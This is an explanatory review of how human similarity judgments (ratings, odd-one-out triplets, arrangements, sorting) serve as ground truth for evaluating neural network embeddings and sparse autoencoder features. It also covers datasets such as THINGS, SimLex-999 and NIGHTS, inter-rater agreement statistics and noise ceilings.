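# Human similarity judgments as ground truth for evaluating model concepts

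## Why are human similarity judgments used to evaluate model concepts?

A human similarity judgment is a person's answer to a question about how alike things are. It can be a rating (how similar are a fox and a wolf, from 0 to 10?), a choice, a ranking, or an arrangement of pictures in which closer means more alike. Psychologists have collected these judgments for decades as indirect evidence of how people sort the world into kinds. More recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks have also used them to check whether something a network has learned matches a human concept. A concept here is whatever a person or a model uses to group things together.

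Researchers treat the human answers as ground truth, meaning they count those answers as correct when they score a measurement or a model. "How alike are these?" is a loose question for that purpose. Researchers use it anyway because of how networks store what they learn, and because there is little else to compare what they learn with.

### Embeddings, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns every image or piece of text into numbers. The values that its internal units take for a given input are its activations, and the list of numbers by which it represents one item is that item's embedding. The list often runs to hundreds or thousands of entries, so an embedding is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of how alike a model treats two items is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **a** and **b**:

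$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, it is 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so it is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8).

A feature is a unit or direction inside the model that responds to some inputs and not others, and it is smaller than an embedding. Researchers use the word loosely, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes to disagreement over whether a feature is a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a component of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept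 and that the feature causally affect that concept's presence or expression. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces another ambiguity through the literature, where "feature" sometimes means the part inside the model and sometimes the property of the input that the part responds to. It is clearer to use "feature" for the part inside the model and "attribute" for a property of an object, such as its colour or shape.

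Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to interpret. The popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. (The case against neurons is not closed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in one part of a language model are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.) For an activation vector **x**, the autoencoder produces an approximation

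$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training makes two quantities small at once, the error of the approximation and the total activity:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The larger λ is, the fewer features stay on for any one input. Nothing in either formula mentions meaning.

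Researchers work out what an SAE's features mean after training it. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Feature number 31,164,353 had no label at first. The researchers ranked passages of text by how strongly each activated it. The top passages included one about a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, one about guarding the bridge, one comparing another structure to it and one about getting there before sunset, so the researchers labeled the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". They then had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text fitted the label for roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. The text fitted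 well where the feature was most strongly active.

This procedure already relies on a human similarity judgment. Somebody looked at a handful of passages, saw that they were alike, and decided which similarity mattered. The choice of passages also matters. Templeton and colleagues report that the same feature activates more weakly on other monuments, similar bridges and tourist attractions. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert AIZI estimated by eye from the published graph that the label describes fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. On Anthropic's grading scale, the median activating passage is "irrelevant" to the bridge.

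### No answer key

Anyone can check whether a network is right to call a photograph a cat by looking at the photograph, but there is no comparable way to check what a feature means. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, writes that nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, so the field scores SAEs by proxies. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says evaluation is hard for the same reason. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no gold-standard way to assess a dictionary of features and rely on the training loss instead.

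Researchers can measure how far a proxy misleads when they know the true features in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic version of the experiment, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The researchers also tested SAEs on real language models, where the true features are unknown, and froze parts of some SAEs at random values. These scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Because the scores are so close, a high score on this test doesn't establish that an SAE has found what the model uses.

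Feature labels can't serve as an answer key either. Because there are millions of features to name, researchers have a language model write most of the labels from passages that activate the features, and it makes mistakes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of the open model Llama 3.1 and found one labeled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin" because it responds to the string "coff". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined the apparent errors of a model that explains features, and traced 43.5% of them to poor labels in the answer key and only 27% to real errors by the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sensibly offers its labels as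 brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names.

It is also unclear what a correct answer key would contain. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and find several rival theories in philosophy. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, and the same unit can meet one but fail another. The criteria include firing on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role in the computation.

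### Why people, and why similarity

Human judgments are used partly because some papers define interpretability in terms of human understanding. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a human can intuitively grasp its meaning and so distinguish examples that activate it from those that do not. This definition almost makes human evaluation the gold standard by itself, and they accept language models as judges only to the extent that the models' judgments correlate strongly with people's. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, take a similar approach, using existing human annotations as a cheaper substitute for new judgments.

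Human judgments determine whether a feature is interpretable to people. If nobody can sort the feature's examples, it is not interpretable to people, and no further fact could change that. But human intuition has no special authority on the separate question of what the feature does inside the model. Much of the difficulty with human ground truth comes from confusing these two questions.

A person can see that four passages belong together and a fifth does not without being able to say why. Similarity questions can therefore cover concepts that are hard to put into words, and Paulo and Belrose expressly reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning one can state briefly. Similarity judgments also give indirect evidence about people's mental representations, which nobody can observe directly, as Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) point out in *Evaluating (and improving)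 the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. Any table of pairwise similarities implies some arrangement of the items. A brain and a network have little in common physically, but each can yield such a table, and the tables are easy to compare.

### Where the judgments enter

Comparing tables, the oldest of the three uses, treats human similarity judgments as the target that a whole representation should match. Peterson and colleagues collected 120 photographs in each of six categories, such as animals and fruits. Online participants rated the similarity of pairs within a category from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in each category. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with similarities computed from several image networks. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this approach representational similarity analysis. Another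 method is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses a network's embeddings to compute which image it would pick, then scores the network by how often that matches the person's choice. Both methods measure human alignment, the degree to which the model's similarities match people's, but neither evaluates individual features.

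To test a single feature, researchers give people a task that depends on judging similarity. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a person sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and must find the one that doesn't. Guessing gives 20% accuracy; people averaged 65% over 56 features. In the related forced-choice feature test, a person studies images that do and do not activate a feature, then says which of two new images activates it. Researchers don't ask people directly how similar the items are, but people have little to go on except which items seem to belong together. The model's activations, rather than human judgments, determine the correct answer, and the human success rate is the evidence that the feature means something.

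The last use replaces human participants with a formula fitted to earlier human answers. One example is DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), DreamSim's developers adjusted image embeddings to fit human choices on around 20,000 triplets of images. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Such measures can also stand in for people in tests designed for them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the forced-choice test that uses computed perceptual similarity instead of participants. Any fault in the original human answers carries over into the formula, where it is harder to detect.

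### What "ground truth" can mean

All three uses depend on the human answers being both reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is whether a measurement captures what its users say it captures. For example, measuring a person's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same figure on different days and when different people do it. The figure is useful for choosing a hat size but useless for judging intelligence, and repeating the measurement would never reveal that it doesn't measure intelligence.

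SAE benchmarks have a similar problem. Chanin reran one standard score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, five times on the same SAE. At one setting, the results varied by only about 3% of their average, but the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Human answers can also be consistent but misleading. If ten people saw only passages about coffee from the feature that responds to "coff", all ten would presumably answer "coffee", and their agreement would not show that the feature also responds to "coffins".

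Calling human judgments ground truth can therefore mean any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The easiest claim to test is that people agree. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 features, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched on 92.5% of them. Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.87 between two people's scores on the intruder test, from 40 features with three to five trials each. Agreement was high in both cases, but each figure comes from only two people. The two raters in *From Input to Output* were also specialists in the field looking at identical material, so shared training may explain some of their agreement.

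A stronger claim is that the answer stays the same however the question is asked. *DECODE* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which a participant read the examples for two features side by side. The first feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". The comparison showed that the first covered the "sta" words except "state", a boundary the participant judged incoherent. Each feature's explanation had been faithful to its examples, so an evaluation of one feature at a time would have passed both. A second rater working the same way would probably have agreed, and that agreement would have hidden the problem.

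Most evaluations also need the claim that a person's answer is about the concept in question. For a whole representation, that is the concept people have, and for a single feature, it is whatever the feature detects. Klotz and colleagues check the second kind. They match SAE features to attributes that people have marked in photographs, which they call ground truth. Because a feature may track something that merely tends to occur with the attribute, they also make pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from solid to striped, and test whether the matched features switch on or off as they should. A bare similarity rating has no such control. If someone rates the similarity of two birds 8 out of 10, the researcher can't tell from the rating whether the belly affected it.

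## How are similarity judgments collected, and do the methods agree?

Researchers can measure how alike two birds seem to people by collecting ratings, choices or arrangements, or by having people sort pictures into piles. They can also count how often people mistake one bird for the other, without asking about similarity. The procedures differ greatly in how much work they require. A set of *n* items contains *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)/6 triplets, so 100 items make 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triplets.

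| Procedure | What the person does | What the researcher gets | Complete set for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair rating | Rates two items on a scale | A number for each pair | 4,950 ratings |
| Odd-one-out | Picks the item least like the other two | One choice among three | 161,700 choices |
| Triplet with an anchor | Says which of two items is more like a third | One choice between two | 485,100 choices |
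| Arrangement | Places items on a screen, similar ones close together | A distance for every pair | 100 placements |
| Sorting | Puts items into piles | Same pile or different pile | 100 placements |
| Confusion | Tries to tell items apart | Errors or response times for each pair | 4,950 pairs, usually with repeats |

### Rating pairs

Peterson and colleagues had people rate pairs of items, which is simple but slow. According to *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, a person needs 5 to 10 minutes to rate all 66 pairs of 12 items. At that pace, rating the 4,950 pairs of 100 items would take one person between 6 and 13 hours, so researchers usually divide the pairs among many raters.

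Raters use the scale differently, however, so two people who find a pair equally similar may give it different ratings. For *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) had 500 people rate word pairs from 0 to 6 and gave all of them the same 20 pairs as a check. On those pairs, 32 people averaged more than a point above or below the group, so the researchers moved their ratings by one point.

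A single rater's scale can also shift. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that people may drift over a long session because they can't see their earlier ratings. People also tend to stretch the scale to fit whatever they are looking at. Nosofsky and Osth (2026), in *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, wanted to know whether apples are more alike as a group than lamps. Someone who rates only apples for ten minutes will probably use the whole scale on them, which would hide any difference from lamps. Nosofsky and Osth therefore switched at random among 36 categories between trials. On a scale from 1 to 9, pairs of apples averaged 5.64 and pairs of lamps 3.56. They left out pairs from different categories because any two apples look nearly the same after an apple and a backpack, so the ratings within categories would have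 bunched at the top of the scale.

A rating of 8 out of 10 in one study is hard to compare with an 8 in another, even when both use the same scale.

### Choosing within triplets

In choice tasks, people compare items instead of rating their similarity on a scale. In the version with an anchor, a person sees one item and says which of two others is more like it. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses 2,555 such triplets of words, with at least 17 judgments each, and takes the majority answer as the human choice. In the odd-one-out version, which has no anchor, a person picks the item least like the other two. If they pick *j* out of *j*, *k* and *l*, then *k* is more like *l* than like *j*, and *l* is more like *k* than like *j*. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) counts each choice as these two comparisons. The choice doesn't show whether *k* or *l* is closer to *j*.

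People don't have to interpret a scale in the same way to make these choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* notes that they don't even have to be able to say how alike two things are. But a choice doesn't show how much more alike one pair is than another. Someone who finds a fox slightly more like a wolf than like a cat gives the same answer as someone who finds it far more like a wolf.

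Researchers calculate degrees of similarity by counting odd-one-out choices. *From photos to sketches* scores a pair of objects by taking all the trials in which both appeared and computing the share in which the participant picked the third object as the odd one out. This score can be ambiguous, since 50% might mean that everyone finds the two objects moderately alike, or that half the participants find them very alike and the other half don't.

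The third item also affects the answer. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Averaging over many alternatives reduces the effect of any single one, but the average still depends on which items are in the set.

Random triplets also waste many trials when the set is broad. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) worked with 50,000 photographs, where a random draw might contain a fire truck, a banana, a squid and a tiara. They expected people to answer such trials idiosyncratically or at random. Other random triplets have a clear answer, but usually a coarse one. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) write that people's choices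 on random triplets mainly reflect broad categories. For example, almost everyone shown two dogs and a hammer will pick the hammer as the odd one out, so the researcher learns nothing about how the dogs differ.

Roads and Love showed participants a photograph surrounded by eight others and asked them to pick the two most similar to the central one, in order. Each screen gives 13 comparisons, because the first choice is ranked above seven other photographs and the second above six. There were more than 10³⁶ possible screens, so after each round they fitted an embedding to all the answers so far and used it to select the screens likely to be most informative next. They collected answers to 384,277 screens from 5,572 people.

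*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) later turned each screen into six odd-one-out triplets by combining the two chosen photographs with each of the six rejected ones. It kept the central photograph as context for each triplet. This context matters because participants were asked to compare the outer photographs with the central one, not with each other.

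### Arrangement, sorting and confusion

Spatial arrangement is much quicker, because placing 100 items on a screen produces all 4,950 pairwise distances at once. But the instructions can favour one kind of similarity. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes two arrangement datasets that researchers use to evaluate image models, in which participants had to form "semantically meaningful clusters". That wording steers people towards what the objects are and away from their colour or shape.

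The main weakness of asking people to arrange items by similarity on a screen is that the screen is flat. Kriegeskorte and Mur give the example of four items that are all equally different from one another. In three dimensions they would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but no arrangement on a flat surface makes all six distances equal. If the person puts them at the corners of a square, the diagonals are about 1.41 times as long as the sides, so the data show a difference that the person didn't intend. In general, *n* equally different items need *n*−1 dimensions. Someone arranging 100 objects that differ in colour, size, use and origin has to ignore some of these attributes or blend them.

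One remedy is to average the arrangements of many people. This can recover more than two dimensions if different people pay attention to different attributes, although the average may then match nobody's own view. Kriegeskorte and Mur instead have each person arrange all the items first and then several subsets. A program chooses items for each subset whose distances are still uncertain, often ones the person had crowded together, and the person spreads these over the whole screen. Distances from different screens are on different scales, so the researchers rescale them before combining them.

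The same problem arises when people arrange each category separately. *SOLID*, a collection of 3,498 object photographs in 201 sets, needed a second round of pair ratings to put the sets on a common scale. *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) suggests that people usually arrange items only roughly, which would make it too strong to assume that distance is proportional to dissimilarity.

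Sorting is even quicker, since the person only has to put the items into piles. *Convergence in the Bilingual Lexicon* reports a study that used sorting for 192 objects because rating all 18,336 pairs was impractical. But each person's sort records only whether two items share a pile. If the person makes few piles, a fox and a wolf count as identical, but with many piles, the fox may count as no more similar to the wolf than to a spoon. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) cites a comparison on 40 sounds in which pair ratings were more reliable and accurate than sorting, but slower.

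Sorting is quick, so researchers can repeat it to compare different aspects of the same things. In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, participants sorted the names of 80 objects three times: by how the objects look, what they are for and how people handle them. Few of the other datasets specify which aspect people should compare.

Confusion rates measure similarity indirectly. Participants try to tell items apart, and the researcher treats pairs that cause more errors or slower responses as more similar. The method can pick up perceptual resemblances that people wouldn't report. It is much less useful for concepts, because hardly anyone mistakes a photograph of a violin for one of a flute, however alike they think the two instruments are.

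### THINGS and NIGHTS

The largest of these datasets uses the odd-one-out task. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected 4.7 million choices online from 12,340 people, using one photograph of each of 1,854 objects. The choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each pair of objects appeared only about eight times on average, usually with a different third object, which is too few to score most pairs by counting choices.

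Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted an embedding to the choices. Each object *i* starts as a list **x**ᵢ of 90 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the model's probability that a person keeps *i* and *j* together and rejects *k* is

$$p(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

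For example, if the dot products are 3 for *i* and *j* and 1 for each of the other two pairs, the probability is about 79%. Training adjusts the numbers to make people's choices more probable. It never allows a negative number, and it penalizes large totals, which pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The researchers then dropped every dimension on which no object scored at least 0.1. Because the result depends on the random start, they ran the whole procedure 72 times and kept the most reproducible version, which had 66 dimensions. One of the researchers labeled the dimensions by hand, with names such as "plant-related".

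The embedding predicts 64% of the choices it was not fitted to, compared with 33% for guessing. This is close to the best possible score, since people often disagree on the same triplet. Some evaluations score a model directly on the human choices. Others need a similarity for every pair of objects, which they take from the fitted embedding, so their results depend on its assumptions. For example, the embedding measures similarity with a dot product, which is the same in either order, so it assumes that *i* is exactly as similar to *j* as *j* is to *i*.

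NIGHTS, the set of triplets behind the DreamSim measure, covers much finer differences. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make a reference picture and two variations from the same category. Participants said which variation was more like the reference, and the researchers kept only the triplets on which every voter agreed. This makes the training data clean, but a high score on NIGHTS shows only that a measure matches people on easy triplets, not on those where people differ. THINGS keeps the hard triplets, but most of them have an answer from only one person, so nobody can tell whether others would agree.

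### Coffee and cup

Similarity between words can also be confused with association. Hill and colleagues distinguish similarity, which connects a cup and a mug, from association or relatedness, which connects a car and petrol even though they are not much alike. Two popular sets of word pairs do not make this distinction.

The raters for WordSim-353 scored word pairs from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 10 ("VERY closely related") and were told to count opposites as similar. They gave coffee and cup 6.8, more than car and train. MEN contains explicit relatedness scores for 3,000 word pairs. One rater compared each pair with 50 others, and the pair's score is the number of times the rater judged it the more related of the two.

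Hill and colleagues wrote the instructions for SimLex-999 to separate similarity from relatedness. They showed raters examples instead of a definition: synonyms such as cup and mug, near-synonyms such as alligator and crocodile, and pairs such as car and tyre that are related but not similar. They asked unsure raters to consider how close the two words were to being synonyms. About 50 people rated each of the 999 pairs, and the researchers later excluded 99 of the 500 raters, mostly for low agreement with the others. Attention and awareness scored 8.73 out of 10, while leave and enter scored 1.38 and smart and dumb scored 0.60.

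The last score shows how much ratings depend on the instructions. Smart and dumb both describe intelligence and differ only in direction, so one could reasonably call them similar, and WordSim's instructions would have required raters to do so. SimLex measures closeness to synonymy, which is a clearer target than WordSim's but not the only thing people mean by "similar".

To test the effect of the instructions directly, Hill and colleagues also had 100 new people rate the WordSim pairs with the SimLex instructions and question format. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Other researchers had sorted the WordSim pairs into a similar group and a merely related group, each with some unconnected pairs added. In the similar group, the old and new ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, so they put the pairs in much the same order. In the related group, the correlation was only 0.38.

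Researchers still confuse similarity with relatedness. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested whether a language model uses overlapping sets of neurons for concepts that people find similar, using MEN for the human similarity judgments. The overlap correlated strongly with the MEN scores. But a model that used many of the same neurons for "coffee" and "cup" would do well on this test, so the result is better evidence that the neurons track relatedness than that they track similarity.

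Image datasets have the same problem. To avoid biasing participants, the instructions in *From photos to sketches* didn't specify the basis for choosing, so two people can follow them and still choose differently. Shown a cup, a bucket and a coffee bean, one person may group the cup with the bucket because both hold liquid, and another may group it with the bean.

### The same items by different methods

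Few studies collect similarity judgments of the same items from the same people by several methods. Kriegeskorte and Mur did this with 12 shapes and four people, in two sessions a few days apart. The participants arranged subsets of shapes on a screen, judged each pair separately, and placed icons of all 66 pairs along a single line from similar to dissimilar. The group's results from the subset arrangements correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those from the other two methods, which correlated at 0.96 with each other. Repeating the same method on another day gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, so changing the method reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the day did.

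This result is encouraging, but the study was small and used simple material. Participants also dragged items across a screen in all three methods. Even in the pair judgments, they moved one shape nearer to or farther from the other rather than giving a number. The result doesn't show that a single flat arrangement of 100 everyday objects would match ratings of the same objects.

The evidence is less direct for richer material such as videos. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* fitted a 28-dimension embedding to people's similarity choices about videos of human actions, then had 21 new people rate 20 of the videos on each dimension. Similarities computed from the ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the embedding, but the two methods were not independent because the rating scales came from the embedding.

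Hebart and colleagues used their THINGS embedding to predict eight older sets of similarity ratings for items within one category, such as animals or vehicles. Fitting the embedding to 4.7 million triplet choices instead of 1.46 million improved the predictions for seven of the eight sets, by 0.04 on average. So random triplets contain some information about fine differences, but extracting it takes millions of choices.

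Smaller changes to the procedure seem to matter less. Nosofsky and Osth collected their ratings again with a 1.5-second gap between the two pictures, so that participants had to remember the first. The averages for the 36 categories correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Nosofsky and Osth didn't have enough data to say whether ratings of individual pairs correlated as strongly.

The lowest correlation in these comparisons, 0.38, came from giving people a different definition of similarity. It can't be compared directly with Kriegeskorte and Mur's 0.85, because words and shapes are too different. Still, anyone choosing human data for an evaluation should probably read the instructions given to participants before considering whether they rated, chose or arranged items.

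## How much do people agree, and what ceiling does that set?

People who follow the same instructions still give different answers. Their disagreement shows how far to trust the data and limits how well a model can match it, since no model can predict one person's lapse of attention. The best score a model could reach given this disagreement is called the noise ceiling. Researchers often confuse it with the agreement between two people, which is usually much lower.

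### Agreement statistics

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each call 10% of pairs "similar" and the rest "not similar", but choose at random. They will still agree on about 82% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

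Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. The two random raters would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 84% of a set of yes-or-no labels, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.25. That kappa implies that random answers would have agreed about 85% of the time, because one label was so common. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88 for the same labels. A reader who saw only the kappa would probably think the annotators had done badly.

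Kappa also treats all disagreements alike, which is awkward for ratings, because 7 and 8 are much closer than 1 and 8. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a scale, *D*ₒ is usually the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. If *D*ₒ is 2 and *D*ₑ is 8, alpha is 0.75. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, which is useful when each person rates only some of the pairs.

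Alpha falls when people use the scale differently. If one rater scores every pair two points higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly, but alpha is below 1. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, therefore describes correlation as a measure of association, not of strict agreement. Correlation is often good enough for similarity judgments, because most evaluations only test whether a model orders or spaces the pairs as people do.

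The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or chance. It has several versions, and the most important choice is whether to measure the reliability of one person's rating or of an average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports the reliability of both for the same set of grades, given on a scale from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, too low to count as reliable by Krippendorff's standard. The intraclass correlation for the panel's average grade was 0.802, which counts as good.

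### Where the cut-offs for alpha come from

Researchers usually follow Krippendorff in treating data with an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable, and data between 0.667 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. For example, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses these cut-offs to sort 46 models into reliable, tentative and unreliable. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) calls them a common rule of thumb, which seems fair because neither number follows from the formula for alpha.

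Papers differ in how they label agreement scores. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) uses 0.667 as the start of "moderate" agreement, but then says that a score of 0.681 "comfortably exceeds" the threshold for substantial reliability. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package, starts "substantial" agreement just above 0.6, but notes that the right threshold may depend on the context. An alpha of 0.65 is therefore unreliable on the first scale and substantial on the second. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a review of papers that trained models on human labels, also found wide variation in the scores that researchers accepted.

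More basically, a fixed cut-off for alpha doesn't test whether averaged ratings are reliable, because alpha measures how well individual raters agree. Adding raters doesn't systematically change alpha, but it does make the average more reliable. An average over many people can therefore be highly reliable even if they agree poorly with each other.

### From two raters to a noise ceiling

The size of this effect follows from a simple model of ratings. Suppose each item has a true score, which is the average rating that the whole population would give it. Each person's rating is the true score plus an independent error. If the true scores have variance σₜ² and the errors have variance σₑ², the correlation between two people's ratings is

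$$\bar r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Averaging over *n* people leaves the true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by *n*. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the true scores, is therefore

$$R = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/n} = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Researchers often apply it to a split-half correlation. They randomly divide the raters into two halves, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation, *r*, estimates the reliability of averages from only half the raters, so they use the formula with *n* = 2 to estimate the reliability for the full group, which gives 2*r*/(1+*r*).

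A perfect model would predict every true score exactly. Its covariance with the average ratings would be σₜ², so its correlation with them would be

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/n}} = \sqrt{R}$$

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability. For example, suppose 20 people rate each pair and any two of them correlate at 0.30 on average. The average rating has a reliability of 20(0.30)/(1+19(0.30)), or about 0.90, so the ceiling is about 0.95. If a model correlates with the average ratings at 0.60, that is far higher than the correlation between two people. It is also higher than the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the other 19, which would be about 0.52. But the model explains only 0.60²/0.90, or about 40%, of the reliable variance.

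The number of raters also changes the model's score. The table shows the same model's expected score with fewer or more raters.

| People rating each pair | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling | Score of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

This makes raw correlations from different datasets hard to compare. A model that scores 0.52 on one dataset and 0.62 on another may match people equally well on both.

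### "Human level" on word similarity

When Hill and colleagues introduced SimLex-999, they wrote that automatic methods had already reached or surpassed the ceiling set by agreement between raters on older sets such as WordSim-353. Their agreement figures, 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999, were average correlations between individual raters. But researchers score models against the average rating, which is much more reliable than one person's ratings.

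At least 13 people rated each WordSim pair. The correlation between raters is 0.61, so their average rating has a reliability of about 0.95 and the ceiling is about 0.98. SimLex had about 50 raters per pair, which puts its ceiling above 0.99. The formula is only approximate here because these are rank correlations. A model that scored 0.61 on WordSim would agree with the average ratings as closely as two people agree with each other, but it would explain about 39% of the reliable variance. A model that scored 0.80 would still leave about a third unexplained.

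The MEN scores don't allow the same calculation, because each rater compared the pairs with different random alternatives. Two of the developers therefore rated all 3,000 pairs. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.84 with the MEN scores. The developers suggested 0.84 as a realistic upper bound for models. However, an average of two people's ratings is noisy. If the developers and the original raters had the same true scores, correcting for that noise would raise the ceiling to about 0.93.

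The same confusion occurs outside similarity research. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that annotator agreement approximates an upper bound on classifier performance. James, citing simulations by other researchers, advises against treating agreement as a hard ceiling.

On choices, too, a model can match people more often than they match each other. Suppose 60% of people choose one item of a triplet as the odd one out, 30% choose another and 10% the third. Two random people agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), but a model that always gives the most popular answer matches a random person 60% of the time. For the odd-one-out choices in THINGS, *Human alignment of neural network representations* puts the ceiling at about 67%, only slightly above the fitted embedding's 64%.

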